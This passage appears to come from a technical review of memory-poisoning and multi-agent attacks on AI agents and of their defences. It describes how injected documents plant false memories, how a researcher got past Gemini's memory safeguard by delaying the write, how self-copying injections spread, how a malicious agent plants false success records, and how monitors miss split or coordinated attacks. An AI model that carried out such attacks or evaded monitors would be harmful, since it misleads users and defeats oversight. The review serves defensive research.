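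| Model | Preferences and beliefs: saved | Actions: saved | Actions: followed in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Searching for a good template made a large difference. An older attack, which hid the false memory in a made-up user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time for preferences and beliefs.

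To test retrieval and use separately from writing, Pulipaka and colleagues put the false memories directly into a store alongside harmless ones. This gave them enough cases to measure even for models that rarely saved false memories. A separate memory manager retrieved the false memory for 90–98% of questions on a related subject and 3–18% of questions on other subjects. A false preference for one brand of drink may therefore affect almost every conversation about drinks, but few about unrelated subjects such as tax.

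The combined rates for the whole attack ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for related conversations about preferences and beliefs, and from 3.0% to 66.0% for related tasks involving actions. With unrelated questions, they never exceeded 5%. The low end for actions probably belongs to Claude. Multiplying its rates for writing, retrieval and use gives

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.037$$

Claude resisted memory poisoning mainly by refusing to save the false entry. Once a false memory was in its context window, Claude still acted on it in most related tasks.

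How often a model saves false memories also depends on the program around it. GPT-5.5 saved them almost every time in a setup modelled on OpenAI's products, but less often in setups modelled on Anthropic's or Google's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Like the difference between OpenClaw and HERMES, this suggests that developers can reduce the risk without changing the model.

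Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some of the successful attacks on public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results show that the attack works on real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed, because the team had picked attacks that already worked. That selection would also explain why Claude did so much worse here than in the main test.

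*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that research on defences has focused on attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA. That focus is questionable, because an attacker can plant a document without access to the memory store or an account on the system.

### Cases in deployed products

The best-documented case involves Google's Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), a security researcher's account, describes a conditional command that worked against the real product. Google generally stopped Gemini from using sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while it processed untrusted material. The researcher got around this safeguard by delaying the write to memory.

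He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Gemini's summary included a condition for saving false personal details and ended by offering to tell him more. When he accepted, Gemini saved the details, including that he was 102 years old, and later gave this age when he asked. The condition also covered the answer "no", so declining the offer could have had the same result.

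The attack was visible to the user, because the condition appeared in the summary and Gemini showed a notice when it updated its memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. That seems fair when the stored entry is a false age, but less so when the assistant acts on stored instructions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later included permanent memory poisoning among five classes of threat to Gemini-powered assistants. Their 14 attack scenarios used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, which an outsider can send without persuading anyone to upload a file.

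Amazon's Bedrock service lets companies build agents that retain information between sessions. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that indirect prompt injection could poison this memory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite it as evidence that a malicious web page can corrupt an agent's memory in a realistic setting. Like the Gemini case, this was a demonstration by researchers, not a criminal attack.

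In a separate analysis of Bedrock AgentCore, a related Amazon service, Unit 42 warns that the permissions a starter toolkit creates automatically pose a significant risk of access to data across agents, including their memory stores. If an intruder could also write to those stores, AgentPoison's assumption of direct access would be more plausible than it seems.

Companies have also tried to influence the memories stored by real users' AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in fields including finance, health and law. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The makers of free software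 for adding such buttons advertised it as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

Microsoft counted attempts to poison memories, whether or not they succeeded. It reported that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells security products, and it used the report to explain how customers could search for these links with those products. Still, the links are good evidence that businesses see a commercial reason to alter what assistants remember.

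The threat model used for MPBench doesn't cover these buttons. Dash and colleagues assume that an attacker can't send messages as the user, but when someone clicks one of the buttons, the company's text arrives as the user's own request. A safeguard that trusts the user and suspects only outside documents would let it through.

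## Defences against memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues tested whether four prompt-injection defences also protect agents' memory, using attacks from MPBench and harmless examples. The defences range from PIGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, to PromptArmor, which uses a general language model with 70 billion. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the four using memory attacks. All figures in the table are percentages.

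| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 5.33 | 48.33 | 46.66 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 8.67 | 72.78 | 43.33 |
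| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 2.67 | 74.45 | 42.34 |

PromptArmor did best, but no defence, original or retrained, caught half of the weak-signal attacks, which read like legitimate content. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks. Retraining greatly reduced CommandSans's false alarms and almost closed PIGuard's gap between strong-signal and weak-signal attacks, but PIGuard still missed more than half of all attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could practise against the filter would probably do better, as Nasr and colleagues found when they attacked PIGuard with adaptive injections.

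Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice reader a bill in a real supplier's name, with a line saying the supplier has a new bank account. A supplier who had really changed banks would write the same line. A filter that receives only the text must treat both bills the same way, so it either blocks honest suppliers or admits the fraudster. Telling them apart requires the supplier's real account number, which isn't in the text.

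Some false entries become harmful only when combined with a later event. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note to always prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems sensible until a phishing email arrives. It also cites a finding from Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, that detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries.

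Filters do better when the attack contains an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested scanners that find and remove memory-poisoning text in documents before the assistant reads them. The best one scored above 0.96 at locating the hostile passage. Their attacks wrap each false memory in a template designed to trigger a save, which gives the scanner something to detect, but the fraudster's line about a new bank account needs no such template.

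### Rules on what the agent may store

Text that gets past the filter can poison the agent's memory only if the agent saves it. As the simplest first defence, Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may store. The company could let the reader save contact names and records of disputes, but never bank details.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested rules of this kind in the system prompt. A plain instruction not to form memories from outside content did little for some models, and GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. Two other versions worked better. One used an automatic search called GEPA to improve the rule's wording, and the other combined the plain rule with markers around outside text. The team also tested the defences against attackers who knew about them, by rerunning its search for attack templates with access to the defended prompt. The table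 shows the percentage of false preferences and beliefs that each model saved.

| Model | No defence | GEPA rule: original attack | GEPA rule: adapted attack | Rule and markers: original attack | Rule and markers: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
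| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 |

(For DeepSeek under the GEPA rule, the discussion in *Hidden in Memory* gives 21.8% for the adapted attack instead of 25.2%.)

The best defence depends on the model, so a company would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed models. Markers protected Kimi where the GEPA rule failed, while DeepSeek did better with the GEPA rule. The adapted attack was sometimes weaker than the original, which suggests that the search didn't always find the best attack available. An attacker could use whichever of the two worked better.

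These instructions did not stop the models from saving what users directly asked them to remember, but that is the easy case. A strict rule also blocks true and useful facts from documents, and learning those facts is part of the reason to give an agent memory. This would be a bigger problem for a research assistant that could save nothing from its reading than for the invoice system, where a person could update the supplier register instead.

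A rule in the prompt also works only if the model follows it. The surrounding program can enforce a rule more reliably, for example by rejecting any note that contains an account number. Chu describes SSGM, a framework that rejects memory updates if they violate consistency rules set in advance. A rule that each supplier has only one account would catch a second number for an existing supplier, but not a false number for a new supplier, because there would be no earlier number to contradict.

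Screening content before storing it in memory can take little extra computation. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four simple defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. One defence used a language model to screen each turn before the system extracted memories from it. It blocked nine of 2,250 turns and increased token use by 1.5%. None of the four defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the experiment was too small to detect losses of a point or two reliably. An inbox full of payment requests might produce more false alarms.

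### Separating sources before compaction

A claim can also enter memory through compaction, without any explicit decision to save it. Dash and colleagues propose filters that separate trusted from untrusted content during compaction, but did not build any. Another option is to keep most outside text out of the context window.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the main agent start a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the result in its own context and returns only the fields the main agent specified in advance, such as an amount and a date. Ordinary program code checks the format of these values before they reach the main agent. The supplier's email never enters the main agent's context window, so later compaction can't copy sentences from it.

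In tasks that took four tool calls, injections into an undefended agent succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first round, but only 5.88% in the third. Wen and colleagues attribute this to persistence, since the model processes an early injection again at every later step. Their system reduced the attack success rate to 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on Agent Security Bench. With isolation but not the system's extra checks, the rate was 2.19%. The defended agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent, and Wen and colleagues report that the protection also held against adaptive attackers.

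These experiments measured attacks within a task, so they don't show how well the design protects long-term memory. The design would probably stop a hidden instruction to remember something, because none of the fields could contain it. But the invoice reader has to return an account number, and a false number in the right format passes the format check. Once that number is in the main agent's context, the next summary may include it without mentioning the email it came from.

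### Recording where an entry came from

Provenance is a record of where content came from and who handled it. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a signed trust label to each memory and links memories written by the agent to the entries they came from. Without these links, an accurate summary of a malicious document can look just like a summary of a harmless one.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can hide the origin of a claim in three ways, which Louck calls laundering. The agent may rewrite the claim as its own note. A trusted tool may return the attacker's text, so that the text seems to come from the tool. Or the attacker may repeat the claim in several places to make it look confirmed. Let $D(x)$ be the trust level that a defence assigns to an entry $x$, and let $\tau$ be one of these methods or a sequence of them. The defence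 is "malleable" if, for some entry,

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

so that laundering raises the entry's trust level without approval from the user or a trusted source. Louck's system, TMA-NM, is designed to prevent this:

1. The program labels each entry by the channel it arrived through, never by its wording. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can authorise actions. The agent's own notes can inform its answers but not authorise actions, and outside content cannot authorise anything.
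2. Anything derived from outside content keeps the lowest label. This includes summaries, and results from trusted tools that received outside content as input.
3. Before a consequential action, the program checks the value that matters, such as the account number for a payment. If that number came from outside content, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval. The approval works once and only for that exact account and amount.

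Suppose the reader saved the fraudster's account number as a note. TMA-NM keeps the label that CaMeL could lose between sessions, so the payer can't use the number until, for example, the supplier register and the bank both confirm it.

Louck tested five approaches on eight models. The first two numeric columns show how often the agent carried out the attacker's action. The last column shows how often each approach allowed legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

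| Approach | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Score each memory's content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Track derivation, as in *MemLineage* | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Track data within one session, as in CaMeL | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A stricter content check would not have solved the problem. When Louck varied the threshold of a language model that scored memories for maliciousness, the only setting that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

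Every attack in the test that produced TMA-NM's 0% result depended on a value from an untrusted source, and the system does not act on such values without confirmation. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the program enforces this rule and that legitimate work can continue. Another test used Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of cases without the defence and in none with it, and the agent still completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

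Louck also tested attackers who knew the design and put fake confirmations in their text. These attacks failed because the wording of an entry can't change its label. However, the tests did not include attackers who could corrupt a trusted channel, which a real attacker who knew the design would probably try. Louck wrote the benchmark and implemented the competing approaches, so the 47% does not measure the original *MemLineage* system.

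A formal check supports the design, with similar limits. A program examined all 3,270 reachable states of a small model, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no forbidden action. This result assumes that the labels are correct when first written. The system restricts only consequential actions, such as payments, and doesn't try to stop false memories from biasing an agent's answers.

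Correct labels can't establish that a claim is true. If a fraudster breaks into the supplier's mailbox, an email with a false account number does come from the supplier's address. If the fraudster persuades an employee to enter the number in the register, the number gets a trusted label. A second source helps only if it is independent, and a bank form that the same employee filled in from the same email isn't independent.

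Requiring confirmation also takes time. When Louck stopped letting trusted sources confirm outside information, attacks still failed, but the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. Even with this option, someone has to approve actions that lack such confirmation. That seems reasonable for a change of bank account but would be tiresome for every small purchase.

### Discounting doubtful entries at retrieval

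A false entry may already be in the store when the company installs these controls. Wei and colleagues' system, A-MemGuard, compares related memories when the agent retrieves them. For each memory $m_i$, the model reasons about the current request using only that memory, and the program reduces the reasoning to a structured path $\hat{\rho}_i$. It then scores how far each path departs from the full set of paths $\hat{P}_t$:

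$$s_i = \mathcal{S}_{div}(\hat{\rho}_i, \hat{P}_t)$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the program leaves that memory out of the context window. It also stores the rejected path as a "lesson" and compares later plans with it, so the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

Suppose the payer retrieves five notes about a supplier. If four lead to the old account and one leads to the fraudster's, the fraudster's note stands out. A note recording a genuine change of bank would also stand out, at least until enough notes contained the new number.

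Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success rates by over 97% in tests with a health-records agent. Against indirect attacks that create self-reinforcing errors, the reduction was over 60%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was higher than with any other defence they compared. But the method requires extra reasoning for every memory the agent retrieves.

The defence also assumes that most stored entries are harmless. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails against FARMA, an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. The same paper proposes a competing defence, SENTINEL. Wei and colleagues tested attackers who could work out how retrieval operated, but this is different from testing an attack designed to win the vote.

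A single note is also a problem for a consensus check, because there are no other notes to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of how agents form memories under attack, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the consensus check when there is only one record. If the company has just one note about a new supplier, a false account number in it would get past this check.

*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for coordinated poisoning in the metadata of retrieved entries rather than relying only on their content. This might help against many forged notes, but it could miss a single false bank detail, which an attacker can plant without coordinating several entries.

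Retrieval checks can also hide useful memories. One defence in Bhowmik's study used a language model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing it the user's question or the original conversation. The model rejected 2.2% of the memories it judged, but it rejected at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 rejections found that the memory's content justified only two. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, although only three of those 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

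Overall accuracy did not detectably change, so a company that measured only accuracy would not have noticed the missing memories. Such a loss might matter more in the invoice system, where the lost memory could be a warning that a supplier's account is under dispute. Bhowmik suggests, but did not test, giving the model both the question and the original conversation, which would use more tokens.

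### Monitoring the store and undoing the damage

An attack that spans two sessions can look like a normal write in one and a normal read in the other, so Chu argues for auditing memory across sessions. Dash and colleagues suggest checking stored entries against what the agent is authorised to do, such as which services it may contact, instead of against a list of known attacks.

*MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores each memory with a verifier's judgement, records of the memory's use and links to conflicting entries. It uses this information when it retrieves, merges, summarises or archives memories. Agents solved more tasks with it than with the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Monitoring can therefore improve an agent's ordinary work, but task scores don't measure whether it would stop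 an attacker.

In the invoice system, a link between two conflicting account numbers could prompt an employee to phone the supplier. A verifier that judged memories only by whether the task succeeded could make matters worse, because a transfer to the fraudster's account completes without an error and the false note would appear to have worked.

If the supplier complains in June that it hasn't been paid, the company can delete the false note. But by then, the April summary may contain the same number, and an agent may have copied it into the stored routine for late invoices. The derivation links in *MemLineage* could help the company find these later entries. Without them, the company would have to search the text and could miss reworded entries.

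Filtering memories at retrieval leaves the poisoned entry in the store, so the filter has to catch it again each time it is retrieved. In Bhowmik's experiment, the program rejected each hidden memory an average of 2.4 times. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a method for repairing poisoned memory and compares it with using a language model to clean retrieved entries before the agent uses them.

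Stored procedures are harder to repair than stored facts. Dash and colleagues point out that when an agent keeps revising a procedure, later steps may come to depend on the output of the attacker's step. Deleting that step could then break the procedure. Restoring a version from before the attack would discard any legitimate improvements made since.

Rolling back the entire memory store would not recover the money. To trace the affected payments, the company needs a record of the memories the payer retrieved before each transfer. TMA-NM keeps a tamper-evident log of its decisions. When Louck removed the log, neither the attack success rate nor the agent's usefulness changed, because the log is meant to help investigators after an incident.

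## How attacks spread from one agent to another

An attack on one agent can reach others through the messages they exchange or the memory they share. Suppose a hidden instruction takes control of the reader in the invoice system. The checker reads the reader's extract the same day, including anything the instruction made the reader write. The reader can also save a note in shared memory, and the payer may act on it weeks later without receiving a message from the reader.

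### Injections that copy themselves

An ordinary prompt injection makes one agent do something for the attacker. A self-spreading injection also makes that agent repeat the injected text in its output, so the next agent reads it too. In the invoice system, the text would pass from the invoice to the extract, then to the checker's approval and the payer. The payer never opens invoices, but it would still receive the attacker's instruction, apparently from the checker.

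Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) examined injections that pass from one language model to another inside a multi-agent system. Yang and colleagues group this attack with others that spread beyond the agent where they started. These attacks can have aims other than theft. In the CORBA attack, agents pass on behaviour that blocks their work, so the service fails for everyone. In the Flooding attack, false knowledge spreads through conversation and persists in memory.

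Agent Smith, a 2024 attack that spreads between agents through an image, is the best-known early case. Baek and colleagues record no test of a defence against it. The models of that time are long out of date, but the Agent Smith paper also modelled the attack's spread as an epidemic, which is still a useful approach.

A made-up example shows the basic idea. Suppose each affected agent reaches four others, and each of those adopts the content with probability 0.3. The expected number of new cases per affected agent is

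$$4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$$

so each round of infections is, on average, a fifth larger than the last. At a probability of 0.2, the number is 0.8, and the spread dies out after an average of five cases, including the first. These are only averages. Even at 1.2, the spread has about a 60% chance of dying out by luck, if the agents adopt the content independently of one another. A single test in which an injection fails to spread is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

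The example assumes that there are always new agents to reach and that none recovers. A textbook epidemic model drops both assumptions. Let $p$ be the share of agents affected, $\beta$ the rate at which an affected agent passes the content on when nobody else has it yet, and $\gamma$ the rate at which affected agents recover, for example because the program clears their context windows. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \beta p(1-p) - \gamma p$$

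The factor $1-p$ slows the spread as fewer unaffected agents remain. If $\beta$ is no larger than $\gamma$, the content disappears. If $\beta$ is larger, the affected share settles at $1 - \gamma/\beta$, which is two-thirds when $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$.

Filtering messages lowers the transmission rate $\beta$, and clearing context windows more often raises the recovery rate $\gamma$. Shared memory can undo the benefit of clearing, because an agent may retrieve the same content again. The epidemic model also assumes that agents are interchangeable and equally likely to meet, which fits a large group better than three agents in a fixed pipeline. If all the agents run on one language model, they may also tend to accept or reject the same text.

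To estimate these rates for a real system, testers have to record how far each attack spreads. Yang and colleagues point out that a single attack success rate for the whole system doesn't show whether an injection was stopped at the first agent or spread through several before being blocked.

### A false record of past success

Some teams of agents store their successful discussions and consult them when a similar task comes up. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested whether a malicious member could exploit this through an attack called MIMPA. The member can't edit the memory and can only take part in discussions like any other agent.

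1. The attacker picks a future question and a wrong answer to it. It then writes a false correction that supports this answer but claims to apply only to that narrow case.
2. During earlier tasks on similar subjects, the malicious agent answers correctly and adds the correction to its response. The correction doesn't concern the current task, so the team still gets that task right.
3. The program stores the discussion, including the correction, as a success.
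4. When the chosen question comes up, the program retrieves the discussion and shows it to every agent. The malicious agent can then point out that the correction fits the question.

In the experiments, three agents, one of them malicious, discussed each question for two rounds and settled the answer by majority vote. Each run had ten earlier tasks, and the attacker could use three of them to plant the correction. Ahn and Chang took 100 target questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro requires reasoning in many subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams.

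The table shows how often the team switched from the right answer to the attacker's answer, as a percentage of the questions it got right without an attack. In the first condition, the malicious agent stated the correction during the final discussion, and the memory was clean. In the second, the memory contained the correction, but an honest agent had replaced the malicious one. The third combined the poisoned memory with the malicious agent.

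| Model | Test | Correction stated directly | Poisoned record alone | Poisoned record and malicious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | TruthfulQA | 18.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | MedMCQA | 11.9 | 49.3 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | 2.4 | 48.8 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | TruthfulQA | 2.1 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MedMCQA | 7.6 | 64.6 | 89.9 |

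Gemma was better than GPT-5.4-nano at rejecting the direct claim but worse at resisting the full attack. A model's resistance to persuasion by another agent is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat its team's records.

In one MMLU-Pro question, agents had to calculate a net price after discounts. When the malicious agent argued for $4,738.42, an honest agent worked out the correct price of $4,210.78 and attributed the other figure to an arithmetic error. An honest agent also calculated $4,210.78 when the same claim came from the team's memory, but it chose $4,738.42 because the record seemed to cover this case.

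Ahn and Chang also measured the probability that Gemma's honest agents assigned to each answer. With a poisoned record, the agents gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before they had heard from the malicious agent. That rose to 0.86 in the second round if the malicious agent cited the record. Without a poisoned record, the probability was 0.03 after the malicious agent's direct claim.

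Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to the credibility of past success. That is plausible, but the two conditions also differ in other ways. The honest agents see the retrieved correction before they first answer, but hear the direct claim only after they have committed to an answer. The memory can also contain up to three copies of the correction. Showing the same records without describing them as successes would separate the effect of credibility from those of timing and repetition. The malicious agent also has a vote, so when it is present, the attack needs to win over only one of the two honest agents.

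G-Memory, a more selective memory system, retrieved the poisoned record less often and reduced the full attack's success to between 22.2% and 39.5% with GPT-5.4-nano, and to about half with Gemma. In one case, GPT-5.4-nano on TruthfulQA, the record alone was less effective than the direct claim (13.9% against 25.3%).

The attacker in these experiments knew the whole sequence of tasks in advance, which few real attackers would. But the basic memory stored only discussions whose answers matched an official answer key. A company rarely has such a key and might store many wrong answers as successes. Even with a perfect key, it would check only the team's final answer, and the other statements in the discussion would go into memory unchecked.

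### How the arrangement of agents affects spread

The arrangement of agents determines which messages each one receives. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an attack called AiTM ("agent-in-the-middle"). The attacker controls none of the agents but can intercept and change the messages sent to one of them. A separate language model reads those messages, writes instructions for the victim, and revises the instructions if they aren't working. Baek and colleagues compare AiTM with the privacy experiment MAMA.

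The team tested four layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, agents lower down discuss the task and report to agents above them. In a complete layout, everyone can message everyone else, and in a random one, the connections change with each task. These are some of the success rates, as percentages, for agents built with the AutoGen framework:

| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
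|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the answer letter on biology questions | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Add an unwanted function to a program | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Make the system refuse biology questions | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |

The chain was far more vulnerable than the other layouts only when the attacker wanted to change an answer. He et al. suggest that a wrong answer is easy to notice, so agents that can discuss it may object. An extra function doesn't stop a program from working, and the other agents seem to accept it more readily.

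The victim's position mattered as much as the layout. In the complete layout, altering the messages sent to the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate on the biology letters from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate for the chain. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised the same rate from 40.7% to 67.4%. The ranking of layouts in the table therefore depends partly on which agent the researchers chose to attack.

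He and colleagues also attacked two systems whose agents play roles in a software company. MetaGPT's agents work in a chain without a monitor, and the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or the product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of tests through the technology officer or the programmer, who both take part in writing the code. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, so narrowly defined messages may help block attacks in phases where the attacker's goal is out of place.

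In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used MAMA to measure leaks of private data. One agent holds a synthetic document with personal details, and another tries to obtain them by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. The score is the share of details that the attacker's final message reveals after up to ten rounds. With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, 25.3% of the details leaked when every agent was connected to every other, compared with 15.1% in a tree and 13.0% in a chain.

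A chain leaks less on average than a complete layout, largely because most of its agents are farther apart. In the six-agent chain, an attacker at the second position obtained 21.8% of the details held by the first agent, compared with 13.5% at the third position and 1.3% at the far end. Neighbours in the chain leaked about as much as pairs in the complete layout, where all agents are neighbours.

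The pattern was weaker in models that leaked little. GPT-4o leaked about 5% or less in every layout. With four GPT-4o-mini agents, the tree layout leaked more than the complete one. Most leaks happened in the first three or four rounds. Dates and places leaked far more often than names, and identifiers such as credit card numbers hardly leaked. Liu and colleagues used a subtle attacker because a more openly malicious one often triggered refusals.

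Chains did badly against AiTM but well in MAMA, probably because information in a chain passes through each agent in turn. An attacker who changes a message at one point can mislead every later agent, since none of them sees the original. But a private detail may never reach a distant agent, because any agent on the way may leave it out.

The invoice pipeline has both properties, but it also has a notes file that every agent can read, so information in the file can travel from the reader to the payer in one step. A diagram of the messages alone would show a chain, but the file connects the agents almost as closely as a complete layout does.

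### Trust between agents

An agent can reveal too much even when the agent asking has no hostile purpose. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) paired an agent that holds sensitive information with one that needs help. In one scenario, a project manager's agent asks about personnel costs for a budget. The total is enough, but the agent holding the information might also send names and salaries.

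The team set the holder's trust in the other agent to low, medium or high and recorded 1,488 conversations in 19 scenarios. Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of conversations in which the output goes beyond the minimum the task requires:

$$\text{over-exposure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations in one scenario at one trust level. The value $e_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ reveals anything beyond the minimum and 0 if it doesn't, so a single unnecessary job title counts as much as a complete salary list.

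In Xu and colleagues' experiment, higher trust improved task success but also increased over-exposure, across several models and frameworks. This result follows partly from the design, because they defined higher trust partly as less strict refusal and more detailed answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these settings involve a trade-off than that trust arises in this way when agents work together. Still, developers choose such settings, and an attacker who takes over a highly trusted agent will benefit from them.

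Two defences reduced over-exposure and made it less sensitive to the trust level. One splits a secret among several agents, so that reconstructing it requires a minimum number of pieces. The other adds a guardian agent that supervises disclosures.

### Defences on messages and delegation

If agents sign their messages with cryptographic keys, a recipient can detect a message changed in transit. This should stop AiTM as long as the attacker can't obtain a key or change the message before the sender signs it. Yang and colleagues list several systems that give agents verifiable identities, including BlockA2A. But a valid signature doesn't show that a message is safe. A reader controlled by an injected instruction would sign the infected extract with its own key, and Ahn and Chang's malicious agent was a legitimate member of its team, so its signatures would be valid too.

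Recipients also need to know where content came from before it reached the sender. Yang and colleagues warn that even when each exchange is valid on its own, a translation or summary can remove the record of origin that a later decision depends on. Maris, one of the systems they review, checks declared flows of messages and tool data against a policy. Other systems attach tracking labels to derived data, much as TMA-NM does for memory. These controls are harder to apply when an agent thoroughly rewrites the content or passes it through a channel the program doesn't check.

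Against MIMPA, each statement in a record would need its own label, so that a later agent could tell one member's unverified claim from the answer the team had checked. A label on the whole record wouldn't have been enough, because the record came from a successful discussion. Ahn and Chang recommend validating individual contributions before reuse, but they didn't test a defence that does so.

Delegation needs a similar restriction. An agent that hands over a task should pass on only the permissions the task requires, and never more than it has. If $P_k$ is the set of permissions held by the $k$th agent in a sequence and $T_{k+1}$ is what the next task requires, the rule is

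$$P_{k+1} \subseteq P_k \cap T_{k+1}$$

In the invoice system, the finance department could authorise one payment of a stated amount to the account in the supplier register. The checker could pass on that permission or narrow it, but couldn't add another account. Even if a self-spreading injection reached the payer, the bank would refuse a transfer to the fraudster. The payer could still make the permitted payment for goods that never arrived, because the rule limits an agent's actions but doesn't test whether the task is honest.

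Yang and colleagues describe Agentic JWT, which ties each authorisation to the user's intent and the current workflow, and SentinelAgent, which verifies intent along a chain of delegations. Both proposals belong to the newer, less established part of their corpus. Cancelling a permission can also come too late, because an agent may already have used it or passed it on.

### Monitoring the whole message graph

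A monitor can detect some attacks only by examining several agents together. G-Safeguard, as Liu and colleagues describe it, represents the agents' discussion as a graph and uses a graph neural network to look for anomalies. It then changes the connections between agents to help the system recover from prompt injection. SAIGuard, a later system in Yang and colleagues' review, predicts how a message would change the recipient's state and can block the message before delivery.

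These monitors depend on what they can observe. A monitor beside one agent may have a detailed history of its neighbours but miss a pattern across the system. A central monitor covers more agents but often has coarser logs, and an attacker who compromises it can undermine oversight of them all. A graph built only from messages would miss the link between an agent that wrote a poisoned note and one that read it a month later. If an attacker splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces, a check on each message may pass them all. If agents coordinate secretly, their messages can look innocent even when read together.

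Ahn and Chang tested a monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, that read the full discussion and the retrieved records after each task and rated how suspicious they were. An attack counted as successful only if the monitor flagged neither the planting tasks nor the final one. Under this criterion, the success rate with GPT-5.4-nano and the basic memory fell from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA, from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA.

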